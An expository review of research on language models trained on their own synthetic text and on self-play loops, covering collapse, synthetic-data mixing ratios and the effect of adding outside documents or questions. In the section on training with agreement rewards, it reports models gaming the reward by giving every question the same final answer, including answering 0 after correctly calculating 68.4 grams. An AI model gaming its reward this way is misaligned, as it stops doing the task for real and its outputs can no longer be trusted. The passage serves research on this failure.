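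### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Small models might fail at self-training only because they write poor text. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public pretraining data. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. Each round started from the previous round's weights, unlike in the TinyStories experiments.

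The team had some models generate text without a prompt and others continue the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from the original pretraining data. The task score in the table is an average over six standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

| | 7B: task score | 7B: perplexity | 13B: task score | 13B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
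| Round 3, no prompt | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| Round 3, 3-token prompts | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| Round 3, 64-token prompts | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

No setting raised the average task score in any round. Perplexity on the pretraining data fell in only one case, when the 13B model trained on its first batch of unprompted text, and by round 3 it had risen above its starting value. The drop may not be real, since another measurement in the same paper shows perplexity rising slightly in that round.

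Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering three billion tokens generated by the 7B model, keeping only the third to which the model assigned the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the average task scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 for the starting model. Keeping the middle third therefore avoided the loss but brought no gain, as one would expect from a filter based on the model's own confidence.

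To check whether the training procedure itself caused the decline, they trained the starting models on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers use in the next stage of pretraining. Perplexity fell for both models. The 7B model's average task score rose to 60.6, while the 13B model's stayed at 65.3. Training on outside text thus prevented the decline in both models.

The synthetic text got worse with each round. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the 7B model's unprompted passages above passages from the original data 10.8% of the time in round 1 and 1.4% in round 3. When each synthetic passage began with a 64-token prompt of human text, the figures were 19.1% and 12.9%, so the prompts slowed the decline. The diversity of the text had no consistent relation to the task scores.

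The declines are small, at most 2.2 points on the tasks over three rounds, and the data don't show where they would end. Nakamura and colleagues call them collapse, but they are better evidence that this loop doesn't improve a model than that it would ruin one. The paper concludes that successful self-improvement elsewhere depends on human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of the self-training runs included such a pipeline.

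### Measured mixing ratios

Developers who mix synthetic text into pretraining usually want a better model from a single training run. Several studies have measured what share of synthetic text works best for this, and the best share depends heavily on the type of text.

The largest of these experiments is in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. A team led from Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from unfiltered web pages. Most of the synthetic text came from a separate model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia, turned them into questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines.

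For pages in the Wikipedia style, the best share was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the share for rewritten pages. The 30% figure is approximate because the search included no shares between 20% and 50%, though separate runs at 33% also did well.

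Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. Mixes with 33% and 67% rewritten text gave similar results, although larger models did slightly better with 33%. For textbooks, 33% was much better than 67%.

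Other studies find that mixtures work better than synthetic text alone. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports this for every prompt it evaluated. Adding the original web text mainly restored performance on tests of common sense and everyday language. In one comparison, replacing half of a high-quality web dataset with rewritten low-quality pages raised the average test score by 1.17 points. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) examined a case where real text is scarce, training a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million real tokens. Carefully tuned repetition of those tokens gave a loss of 3.55, and mixing in rephrased versions of the same documents lowered it further.

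Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, found that models did worse as the proportion of synthetic data in pretraining rose. This finding may differ from the positive results because of the kind of synthetic text used, which also mattered in the Meta study.

In most of this work, a separate model writes the text and brings knowledge from its own training. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this outside source of knowledge. The method finds pairs of related documents in the pretraining corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trains the model to write the second document when given the first. The model then generates new documents from the whole corpus. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one trained with the same amount of computation on repeated passes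 over the corpus. It achieved a significant fraction of the improvement gained from 20 times as much real text.

This comes closer to self-improvement than rewriting by an outside model, but it is still consistent with the theory. The corpus contained connections between documents that ordinary training had missed, and the method made them easier to learn. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text with this method, when training on a trillion tokens in total, was 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion. The larger model's optimum could be higher, because 25% was the highest share tested.

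| Study | Who wrote the synthetic text | Size of trained model | Synthetic share that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewriting web pages | 200M–1B in the ratio search | About 30%; up to 50% for questions and answers in small runs |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Mistral-7B-Instruct, writing textbooks | 200M–1B in the ratio search | Often below 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |
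| *Continually self-improving AI* | A model trained on the same corpus | 3B | 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | A model trained on the same corpus | 6B | 25%, the highest share tested |

These shares also depend on what the synthetic text replaces. In Yang and colleagues' trillion-token setup, the real corpus had only 50 billion tokens, so even at a synthetic share of 12.5%, the model trained on every real document between 17 and 18 times. Synthetic text had to be more useful than another repetition of the same documents, which is a much lower standard than being more useful than new ones.

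### Why one round does not settle the ratio for many

The ratio studies tested only a single round of training, so they don't show that a self-training loop needs about 70% human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* states that it did not investigate effects over several generations. Its generator was also larger than any of the models trained on the generated text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful to a 1-billion-parameter student than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, although a 70-billion-parameter generator brought no further gain. In a self-training loop, the student generates its own training text, so the generator has no size advantage. Yang and colleagues note that even with a strong teacher, the student's gains soon level off near the teacher's own performance.

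A calculation shows how the same ratio of real to generated text can help in one round and do harm in the next. Suppose a model that learns some quantity from real text has an expected squared error of 1. A generator trained on other data also has an error of 1, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. A new model then learns from an equal mixture of the real text and the generator's output, with enough of both to make sampling error negligible. Its mistakes are the average of the other two models' mistakes, so its expected squared error is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. For this round, 50% is the best possible share of generated text.

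In round two, the new model becomes the generator, and the developer mixes its output half and half with the same real text. Three quarters of the next model's estimate then comes from the real text and one quarter from the outside generator, so the error is (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625, up from 0.5 in round one. In round three it is about 0.78, and it keeps rising toward 1, the error from the real text alone, because each round halves the influence of the outside generator.

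But if the synthetic share stays at 50% and the real half of the mixture is new in every round, the error falls to 0.375 in round two and 0.34 in round three, and approaches one third.

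## Experiments: self-play with no outside data

Most of the retraining loops above had no mechanism for separating good synthetic text from bad. R-Zero adds one, a vote among the model's own attempts, and uses no human input after pretraining except a fixed prompt, so it directly tests whether a model can keep improving on its own questions and answers.

### R-Zero round by round

The proposer and the solver start as copies of one pretrained model and train in turn. In each round, the proposer first trains for five updates while the solver stays fixed. Its reward is highest for questions on which half of the solver's attempts agree. The proposer then stays fixed and writes the round's questions, and the solver trains for 15 updates on those that pass the gate. Each solver attempt that matches the pseudo-label is rewarded.

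The penalty for near-duplicates depends on their share of the batch. If a fifth of a batch consisted of variants of the baker's problem, each variant's reward would fall by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6. When Huang and colleagues removed this penalty, the solver's final mathematics score fell by 3.3 points. Removing the gate lowered it by 1.7 points.

They ran the loop for four rounds on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

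| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

*Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks*

Most of the gain came in the first round. The 4B model gained 5.5 points in that round and only one more over the next two, then lost 2.6 in the fourth, which left it 3.9 points above its starting score. An 8B model gained about five points in three rounds. Training the proposer helped, since a 4B solver that practiced on questions from an untrained proposer scored only 44.36, according to Huang and colleagues.

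Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels got worse. With GPT-4o as the judge, their accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. With Google's Gemini, it fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds, then to 42% in the fourth. The two measurements differ by up to 14 points, but both show a steep decline. One reason is that the proposer wrote harder questions, as intended, which are better practice but make the vote less reliable. The solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the questions from round 3.

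Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the falling scores. In round 3, Gemini judged 51% of the labels correct for the 0.6B model, 52% for the 1.7B model and 49% for the 4B model, yet only the 4B model improved. In round 4, the 1.7B model regained 1.2 points although just 45% of its labels were correct. Changes this small could be chance, so wrong labels could still be responsible, but the figures show no fixed accuracy below which training stops working.

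Keeping the two roles in separate networks also helped. When one network played both roles, its score peaked at 47.31 in the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and its labels were less accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Fifteen rounds of six methods

Four rounds are too few to distinguish a dip from a lasting decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports training Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds with each of six methods. Three were R-Zero, SPIN and Absolute Zero. The others were STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions; R-Diverse, a self-play method designed to keep the questions varied; and a bare loop with no task selection or reward shaping.

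| Method | Peak accuracy (round) | Accuracy in round 15 | Accuracy when the alarm stops training (round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 42.99% (4) | 28.93% | 42.99% (4) |
| STaR | 45.43% (9) | 36.37% | 44.87% (6) |
| SPIN | 47.55% (7) | 37.41% | 46.61% (6) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27% (9) | 41.58% | 47.22% (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.74% (9) | 44.32% | 47.86% (8) |
| R-Diverse | 49.91% (8) | 45.47% | 48.36% (7) |

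*Accuracy on held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems*

In all six runs, accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined. The largest fall, from 42.99% to 28.93%, was in the bare loop, according to the paper's tables and appendix, although one passage describes that run as R-Zero. R-Zero lost only 4.4 points after its peak. R-Diverse reached a higher peak and then also lost 4.4 points, so more varied questions raised accuracy but did not reduce the later decline.

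R-Zero peaked in round 9 here but in round 3 in Huang and colleagues' own experiment with the same model. The two teams used different learning rates and different amounts of training per round, so their round counts are not directly comparable. These results do not establish a general number of rounds for which self-play works.

The six methods also differ in how much they rely on outside help. In their original forms, STaR compares the model's answers with known ones, SPIN imitates human-written responses, and Absolute Zero runs code. The team gave all the methods a common verifier, so it is hard to tell how much of this help remained. According to the appendix, the bare loop checked its answers against true ones. If so, its decline, the worst in the table, occurred without wrong pseudo-labels.

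The alarm in the last column goes off when novelty falls below a tenth of the first round's value. The paper defines novelty as how much worse a small language model trained on one round's text predicts the next round's text than its own training text. If the model's average loss per token is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, novelty is 0.3. If that was the first value, the alarm goes off below 0.03.

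In every run, the measure fell below the alarm level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive low rounds gives an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% in round 15 and 47.2% for the best checkpoint of each run. Using a labelled validation set instead gives 47.0%, but this requires correct answers, which the alarm does not.

Accuracy kept rising for up to four rounds after a low reading, so a low reading does not mean that nothing is left to learn. The data may also still be changing. With an exact fit, a KL divergence of 0.2 between two rounds and a 0.2 loss in entropy cancel out, giving a reading of zero. The small model also has to be fitted to the current subject. When the team switched a loop from mathematics to coding without refitting the small model, the alarm came two rounds after the peak.

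Between the bare loop's peak and round 15, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.64 to 1.41. The model had not only become more consistent, because its single-attempt accuracy also fell and it could no longer solve problems that it used to solve.

### Training on agreement alone

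R-Zero changes its questions and its labels at the same time. Other experiments isolate the effect of the labels by taking the questions from people and withholding the answers. Their loops are less closed than R-Zero's, but they show more clearly how much voting can achieve.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes one such loop for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model writes 32 solutions to each question, and the most common answer serves as the pseudo-label. The team trained the model on three sets of contest mathematics and tested it on recent contests not included in them. With each set, peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's. With two of them, MATH and older AIME problems, it was about the same as when training with true answers.

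The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The model had begun to answer every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued past two passes through the data.

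*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 updates on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B was answering 0 to everything. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

R-Zero has some protection against this. It sets the pseudo-labels before it starts updating the solver, so the solver cannot raise its reward during a round by changing the vote. A solver that always answered 0 would also give the same answer in all ten samples, and the gate would reject every question. These two safeguards may be why R-Zero declines slowly instead of collapsing.

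He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rise and the fall by a single mechanism, which they call sharpening. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts at a question gives the majority answer. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded solution by e^(1/β) and then rescales, so the new share is

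p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, this multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7. A share of 60% becomes 80% after one update, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates move the share in the same direction, but less far. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time, whether it is right or wrong, so a mistake shared by 60% of attempts eventually appears in all of them.

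To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on single questions, using a closely related reward for confidence. On 22 of 25 questions, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. On the other three, the preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

The theorem covers only the question being trained on, and training can affect other questions differently. In another test, the team trained the model on six questions, one at a time, where its most confident attempt was usually wrong. The model's answers to two unseen questions still went from wrong to right. Training made the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever the answer it already favors is correct. This may be how R-Zero's 4B model kept improving while about half of its labels were wrong.

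On the full DAPO set, voting matched or beat training on true answers at first. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. He et al. tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and tuned four settings, but nearly every run eventually declined. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the questions. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Voting was among the slowest to degrade.

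Agreement is therefore useful when the model's most common answer is usually right and training stops early. It is relatively safe on small sets of questions, where He and colleagues found that the model changes only locally and avoids collapse. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, or when training continues until producing matching answers is easier than solving the problems. Stopping early keeps most of the gain, but researchers usually decide when to stop by checking the model against a few correct answers, which are external data.

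### Why the gains stop

The DAPO runs provide the cleanest evidence that missing outside information can cause a collapse. They used the same model, questions and algorithm, and differed only in the source of the answers. Training on true answers kept improving accuracy after training on votes had collapsed.

Accurate grading does not guarantee lasting improvement either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming and used a program to grade every solution. Accuracy peaked within tens of updates and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The paper attributes the decline to over-optimization, a problem with the training procedure rather than the labels.

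In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own solutions, using known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. One model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 41.6% to 53.9%. But across the tests, gains generally levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds, and the variety of solutions fell even while accuracy rose. Since the questions stayed the same, the models may have run out of useful practice.

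The way a loop samples its training data can also narrow the model. In the 15-round experiment, the models generated text at a temperature of 0.7, with the least likely words (the last 5% of probability) excluded. These settings could explain part of the decline, as a low temperature also made replacement far more harmful in the TinyStories runs. None of the six methods had a control run with unrestricted sampling.

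Repetitive tasks are another possible cause of the plateau. Removing R-Zero's penalty for duplicates hurt performance, and the alarm's timing suggests that the data stops changing before accuracy does. Adding outside questions after the loop had levelled off also produced further gains, which suggests that the supply of tasks was at least part of the problem.

No self-play experiment has separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of self-generated questions. That would take two long R-Zero runs, one with every label corrected but the questions unchanged, and another with new human questions but labels still chosen by the solver's votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works. It also cites evidence that gains can come from test questions in a model's pretraining data, or from rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the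 early gains may therefore come from ability the model already had, which almost any training would have brought out.

### Attempts to keep the loop rising

Choosing tasks better can postpone the decline. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) presents DiagEvo, which keeps a memory of what caused the solver's errors and uses it to guide practice. The solver's average mathematics score rose in each of the first five rounds, reaching 72.3%, then fell to 72.0% in round 6 and 71.4% in round 7. Without the memory, the score peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0% by round 7.

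The memory also seems to have made the votes more reliable. By round 5, the plain loop's pseudo-label accuracy, measured against human-verified answers, had fallen from 83% to 65%. On the same questions, a solver trained with the memory reached 72%, and a stricter confidence filter added three points. DiagEvo thus improved both tasks and labels, and gained two more rounds.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves together with the proposer and the solver. Such a judge is not external by Li and colleagues' test, but it could still help while the model is better at judging than at solving. That advantage soon almost disappeared in Song and colleagues' runs.

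No self-play loop that ran long enough to show a peak improved after round 9. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and most of the tests were in mathematics, where a short final answer makes voting easy. The bare loop's accuracy also rose and then fell with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it peaked in round 5, and with Qwen3-4B on Python tasks, where it dropped from 59.1% in round 6 to 51.7% in round 15.

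Larger models seemed to improve for longer in Huang and colleagues' runs, where the 0.6B model peaked in round 1, the 1.7B model in round 2 and the 4B model in round 3. The 1.7B model's round 2 score was its best by only 0.01 points, so the evidence for this trend is weak. If the trend continued, a much larger model could improve for many more rounds before declining, but these experiments can't show whether a large enough model would avoid the decline altogether.

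## Experiments: adding small amounts of human-written material

In every self-play run that lasted long enough to show a peak, the model had stopped improving by round nine. Several teams have tried to prolong the improvement by adding a small amount of outside material, such as web pages or a few thousand questions.

### Questions from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), built at Meta, uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a web document of up to 5,992 tokens and writes a question whose answer it takes from the text. The solver must answer the question without seeing the document. The collection contains 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects.

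In R-Zero, the proposer has little information that the solver lacks, so the hardest questions tend to get the least reliable pseudo-labels. A proposer given a document can take the answer from the text, so the solver can be trained on a correct answer even when most of its own attempts are wrong.

One of the documents gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer used it to write a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote one about the distance from an alien planet to a star the size of the Sun, given that the planet's moon is the same size as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be 400 times as far away, or about 149.6 million km, which is the distance to the Sun in the document. A proposer can write such a question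 by starting from the known distance and working backwards to the moon's orbit, which is easier than solving the question without being given that distance.

The proposer's reward depends on the share p of the solver's eight attempts that are correct. If v = p(1 − p) is the variance of the results, a valid question earns

exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02).

The proposer's reward is 1 if four of the solver's attempts are correct, 0.82 if two are, 0.37 if one is, and 0.04 if none or all are. Questions in the wrong format receive −0.1. The reward discourages questions that make no sense without the document, because the solver would fail them every time. But nothing checks that the proposer understood the document, so an answer based on a misreading can enter the training data if some of the solver's attempts match it.

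The proposer and the solver both improved during training. When Liu, Jin and colleagues froze the solver at step 200 and gave it questions from later versions of the proposer, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze the proposer instead, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later versions of the solver.

### How much the documents helped

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B's average score on 11 benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, while R-Zero raised it to 39.5%. SPICE also beat R-Zero on three other models, by 2.4 to 4.9 points. However, the two systems differ in more than the documents, such as in their rewards and question formats.

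Liu, Jin and colleagues ran SPICE on Qwen3-4B with and without documents to isolate their effect. The model scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without. The documents therefore account for 3.2 of the 8.1 points the model gained in this test, and self-play alone for the other 4.9. The full system scored a point higher in the main comparison than in this one, so differences of about a point may not be meaningful.

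The reward mattered about as much as the documents. With the documents and Absolute Zero's reward, which is higher the more often the solver fails, the overall score was 40.7%. The separate averages for mathematics and general reasoning imply a figure closer to 42%, but by either figure this reward cancelled most of the benefit of the documents. With R-Zero's reward, the score was much higher, at 43.6%.

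The subject of the documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning. With only general documents, the figures were 44.4% and 37.0%. The mixture gave 50.6% and 35.0%.

An outside test found a smaller advantage for SPICE over R-Zero. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, ran both systems and found that SPICE led by 1.2 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points on Qwen3-8B, compared with 5.4 and 2.4 points in the original comparison. Their version of SPICE used only mathematical documents, so this was not an exact replication, but the result suggests that the benefit of adding documents depends heavily on details of the setup.

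Liu, Jin and colleagues call their collection "near-inexhaustible", but their experiment is too short to test this. Training lasted 640 steps with 128 documents per step, or 81,920 in total, so the loop used each of the 20,000 documents about four times on average. Performance was still improving, so a few passes did not exhaust the collection. The experiment leaves open what would happen after forty passes and whether a steady supply of new documents would have worked better.

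The documents may not have been fresh, either. They came from public web collections of the kind that developers use for pretraining, so the models may have seen many of them before. In that case, the documents would mainly have supplied correct answers about material the models had already read but only partly learned. That can still be useful, but it provides little evidence of how much the loop would gain from text that is new to the model.

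### Finding new pages during training

WIST, developed by Li, Li and colleagues, searches the web for documents during training. A user names a subject, such as physics, and the model divides it into ever narrower topics, then uses each of the narrowest as a search query. The system cleans the pages it finds. Self-play then proceeds as in SPICE, where the proposer reads a page and the solver answers questions without seeing it.

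WIST also learns which topics are worth searching. A question counts as useful if the solver gets it right some of the time. WIST starts by treating each topic as if it had produced one useful question and one useless one. If a topic then produces three useful questions and one useless one, its estimated chance of producing another useful one is 4/6, or 67%. The system usually picks topics with high estimates but sometimes tries uncertain ones. It forgets old results because a topic that was productive early on may have become too easy.

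Qwen3-4B scored 43.1% when trained with WIST and 41.8% with SPICE on the same tests. WIST also beat SPICE by 0.7 and 1.2 points on two other models but lost by 0.7 points on a fourth. New pages therefore brought at most a small advantage over a fixed collection, and some of it may come from the wider range of subjects. WIST was more clearly useful for specializing a model in one subject. After 50 steps of training on physics pages, Qwen3-4B's score on PhyBench, a physics test, rose from 4.73 to 10.01.

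### A few thousand human questions

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a system developed at Tencent that adds questions with answers to R-Zero. The questions are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

R-Few shows the proposer between zero and five of the human-written questions as examples each time it writes a new question. It trains the solver on both the human-written questions and the proposer's, using only those of medium difficulty and giving extra weight to the human-written ones.

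R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B's average score on nine benchmarks from 49.9% to 53.7%. R-Few reached 55.1% with 1% of the questions and 56.7% with 5%. General-Reasoner, a version of the same model trained on the full collection without self-play, scored 56.0%.

R-Few's lead over General-Reasoner is weaker evidence than it seems that self-play can replace 95% of the human questions. The lead comes from a single benchmark, the AMC mathematics competition, where R-Few scored 72.3% and General-Reasoner scored 64.8%. On the other eight benchmarks, General-Reasoner was ahead by an average of 0.1 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B model, R-Few scored 50.7% using 5% of the questions, well below General-Reasoner's 54.3%.

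Adding more questions brought diminishing returns. On the 4B model, the first 2,300 questions raised R-Zero's score by 1.7 points, and the next 9,300 raised it by only 0.8. On the 8B model, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points, so the later questions still added much less on average than the first 2,300.

It is unclear which of the two uses of the questions matters more. Yu, Liang and colleagues removed other parts of the system one at a time, using the 8B model and 5% of the questions.

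| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Proposer not trained by reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No initial training of the proposer on the format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection of questions by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| R-Zero, for comparison | 67.6 | 36.3 |

Without reinforcement learning for the proposer, R-Few did little better than R-Zero in mathematics, even though the proposer still saw human examples and the solver still trained on human questions. The human questions therefore seem to help most when the proposer also learns to adjust to the solver. But none of these versions gives the human examples to only the proposer or only the solver, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

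Indirect evidence suggests that the examples in the prompt help. In R-Zero, the variety of word pairs in the proposer's questions fell by almost half during the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only because the questions became extremely long. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. The questions became harder in both systems, but Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute the increased difficulty in R-Zero mainly to length.

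Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested the effect of adding examples to the prompt, separately from any training. They had models write 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and measured variety by the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of question in a set. Without examples, the highest score was 12.0. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 example tasks, the score was 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0. A small number of examples can make a proposer's questions much more varied, but the test did not measure whether a solver would learn more from them.

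As with SPICE, the subject of the outside material mattered. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took the human questions from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field. Mathematics questions helped in the widest range of fields. Mathematics and physics were strongly linked, as were business and economics.

R-Few delays the plateau, but there is no evidence that it prevents one. The solver trained for only 100 steps, split into ten cycles, each with newly generated questions. The human questions came from a fixed pool, so the experiment does not show what would happen once the solver had learned all it could from them.

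### Outside questions after the loop stalls

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* also tests further training after the novelty alarm has stopped the loop. This training uses only the questions from three public mathematics collections. As before, the model writes its own solutions and checks them by majority vote. Not all of the questions are human-written, because one of the collections, MetaMathQA, consists largely of problems that a language model rephrased.

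The method selects questions that are new to the loop and similar to those the solver gets wrong. To measure similarity, it trains one small language model on the solver's correct attempts and another on its incorrect ones. If a new question has an average loss per token of 1.6 under the first and 1.4 under the second, the difference of +0.2 means that the question looks more like the failures, so it passes this test. "Correct" here only means agreeing with the majority vote, so the failures may include some right answers.

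The team compared rules for selecting up to 3,000 outside questions. Selecting by similarity to failures worked better at every number tested than selecting at random, by difficulty, by novelty alone or by an earlier method. Combining similarity with novelty worked best from 1,500 questions upward, with the largest lead at 3,000.

For Qwen3-4B, the outside questions raised the average mathematics score from 53.55% to 55.67%, and the average over all benchmarks from 47.39% to 49.60%. Both gains exceed 2 points and are probably not noise, since mathematics scores in the main experiments varied by at most about 0.4 points between repeated runs. A version that ignored the stopping rule and kept training on its own questions scored 51.27% in mathematics. More training therefore hurt when it used the loop's own questions but helped when it used outside ones, although the two versions may not have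 trained for the same number of steps.

The outside questions helped even without correct answers, so a lack of useful tasks probably contributed to the plateau. But the team did not test whether a second batch of questions would produce another gain, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement lasts.

### A few correct answers

Other methods take all their questions from outside but only some of the answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* showed how badly voting can fail without any correct answers, so a natural compromise is to supply a few. *TraPO* (2025) uses problems with known answers to judge which of the model's votes on other problems to trust. It reports results close to those of full supervision with 10% of the answers. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report doing better than full supervision with the same share. Their method learns how the model's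 internal features differ between correct and incorrect solutions, and uses this to decide when to trust the model's own judgement.

It may also be possible to choose which problems get true answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects the problems for which a true answer would be most useful and uses pseudo-labels for the rest. In principle, this is more efficient than labelling at random, because an answer that confirms a reliable vote adds almost nothing.

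A few labelled examples at the start do not keep a self-improvement loop improving indefinitely. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with 10% of the data, all easy and labelled, and then trains the model on pseudo-labels for increasingly hard problems. When Yu, Mou and colleagues tested this method, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 37.1% to 40.3%. Further rounds improved the models little or made them worse. Yu, Mou and colleagues suggest that errors in the pseudo-labels had accumulated.

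Repeated corrections might work better. Liu, Qi and colleagues note that some systems regularly use correct answers to recalibrate the verifier, and that performance can decline rapidly without this. Correct answers also seem to matter more as problems get harder. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that even elaborate self-training often did worse than training on correct answers, and did not reliably teach models to solve much harder problems.

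### Getting more from each new document

The experiments above use outside material to improve reasoning. A model in a self-improvement loop may also need to learn new facts, such as the contents of a recent law. In that case, the model has to learn the text itself, and the question is how much it can learn from a small amount.

Ordinary training is inefficient at teaching a model facts it reads only once. After reading once that a baker sold her shop to her nephew, a model may be unable to say who owns the shop, because it has learned the sentence but not a fact it can use. Pretraining partly avoids this problem because important facts appear on many pages in many forms, but a new or specialized document may be the only source of the facts it contains.

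Synthetic continued pretraining, a method described in *Continually self-improving AI*, creates the missing variety. Its main algorithm, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in a document and has a language model write about how they are related, based on the document. A document with 20 of these items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short text can produce a lot of training material. Pretraining then continues on this material.

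Because the rewriting makes a document's facts easier to learn, a loop may need far less fresh human text each round than the total it trains on, as long as the fresh text contains the facts it has to learn.

SEAL, a method MIT researchers introduced in 2025, trains a model to do the rewriting itself. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and updates its weights on those notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Training reinforces the notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write notes that it learns well from. Outside data enters through the passages and through the questions and answers that determine the reward.

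SEAL also tested learning several passages one after another, and the model's performance on earlier passages declined as it learned new ones. New data can therefore add knowledge while removing some that the model gained in earlier rounds. Keeping old passages in the training data should reduce this loss, as accumulation did in the retraining experiments, but each round then takes more compute as the number of passages grows.

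### Doses and gains

The table compares self-play with and without outside material. Each study used its own benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a study.

| Comparison | Outside material | Model | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE with and without documents | 20,000 documents | Qwen3-4B | 40.7 | 43.9 | 3.2 |
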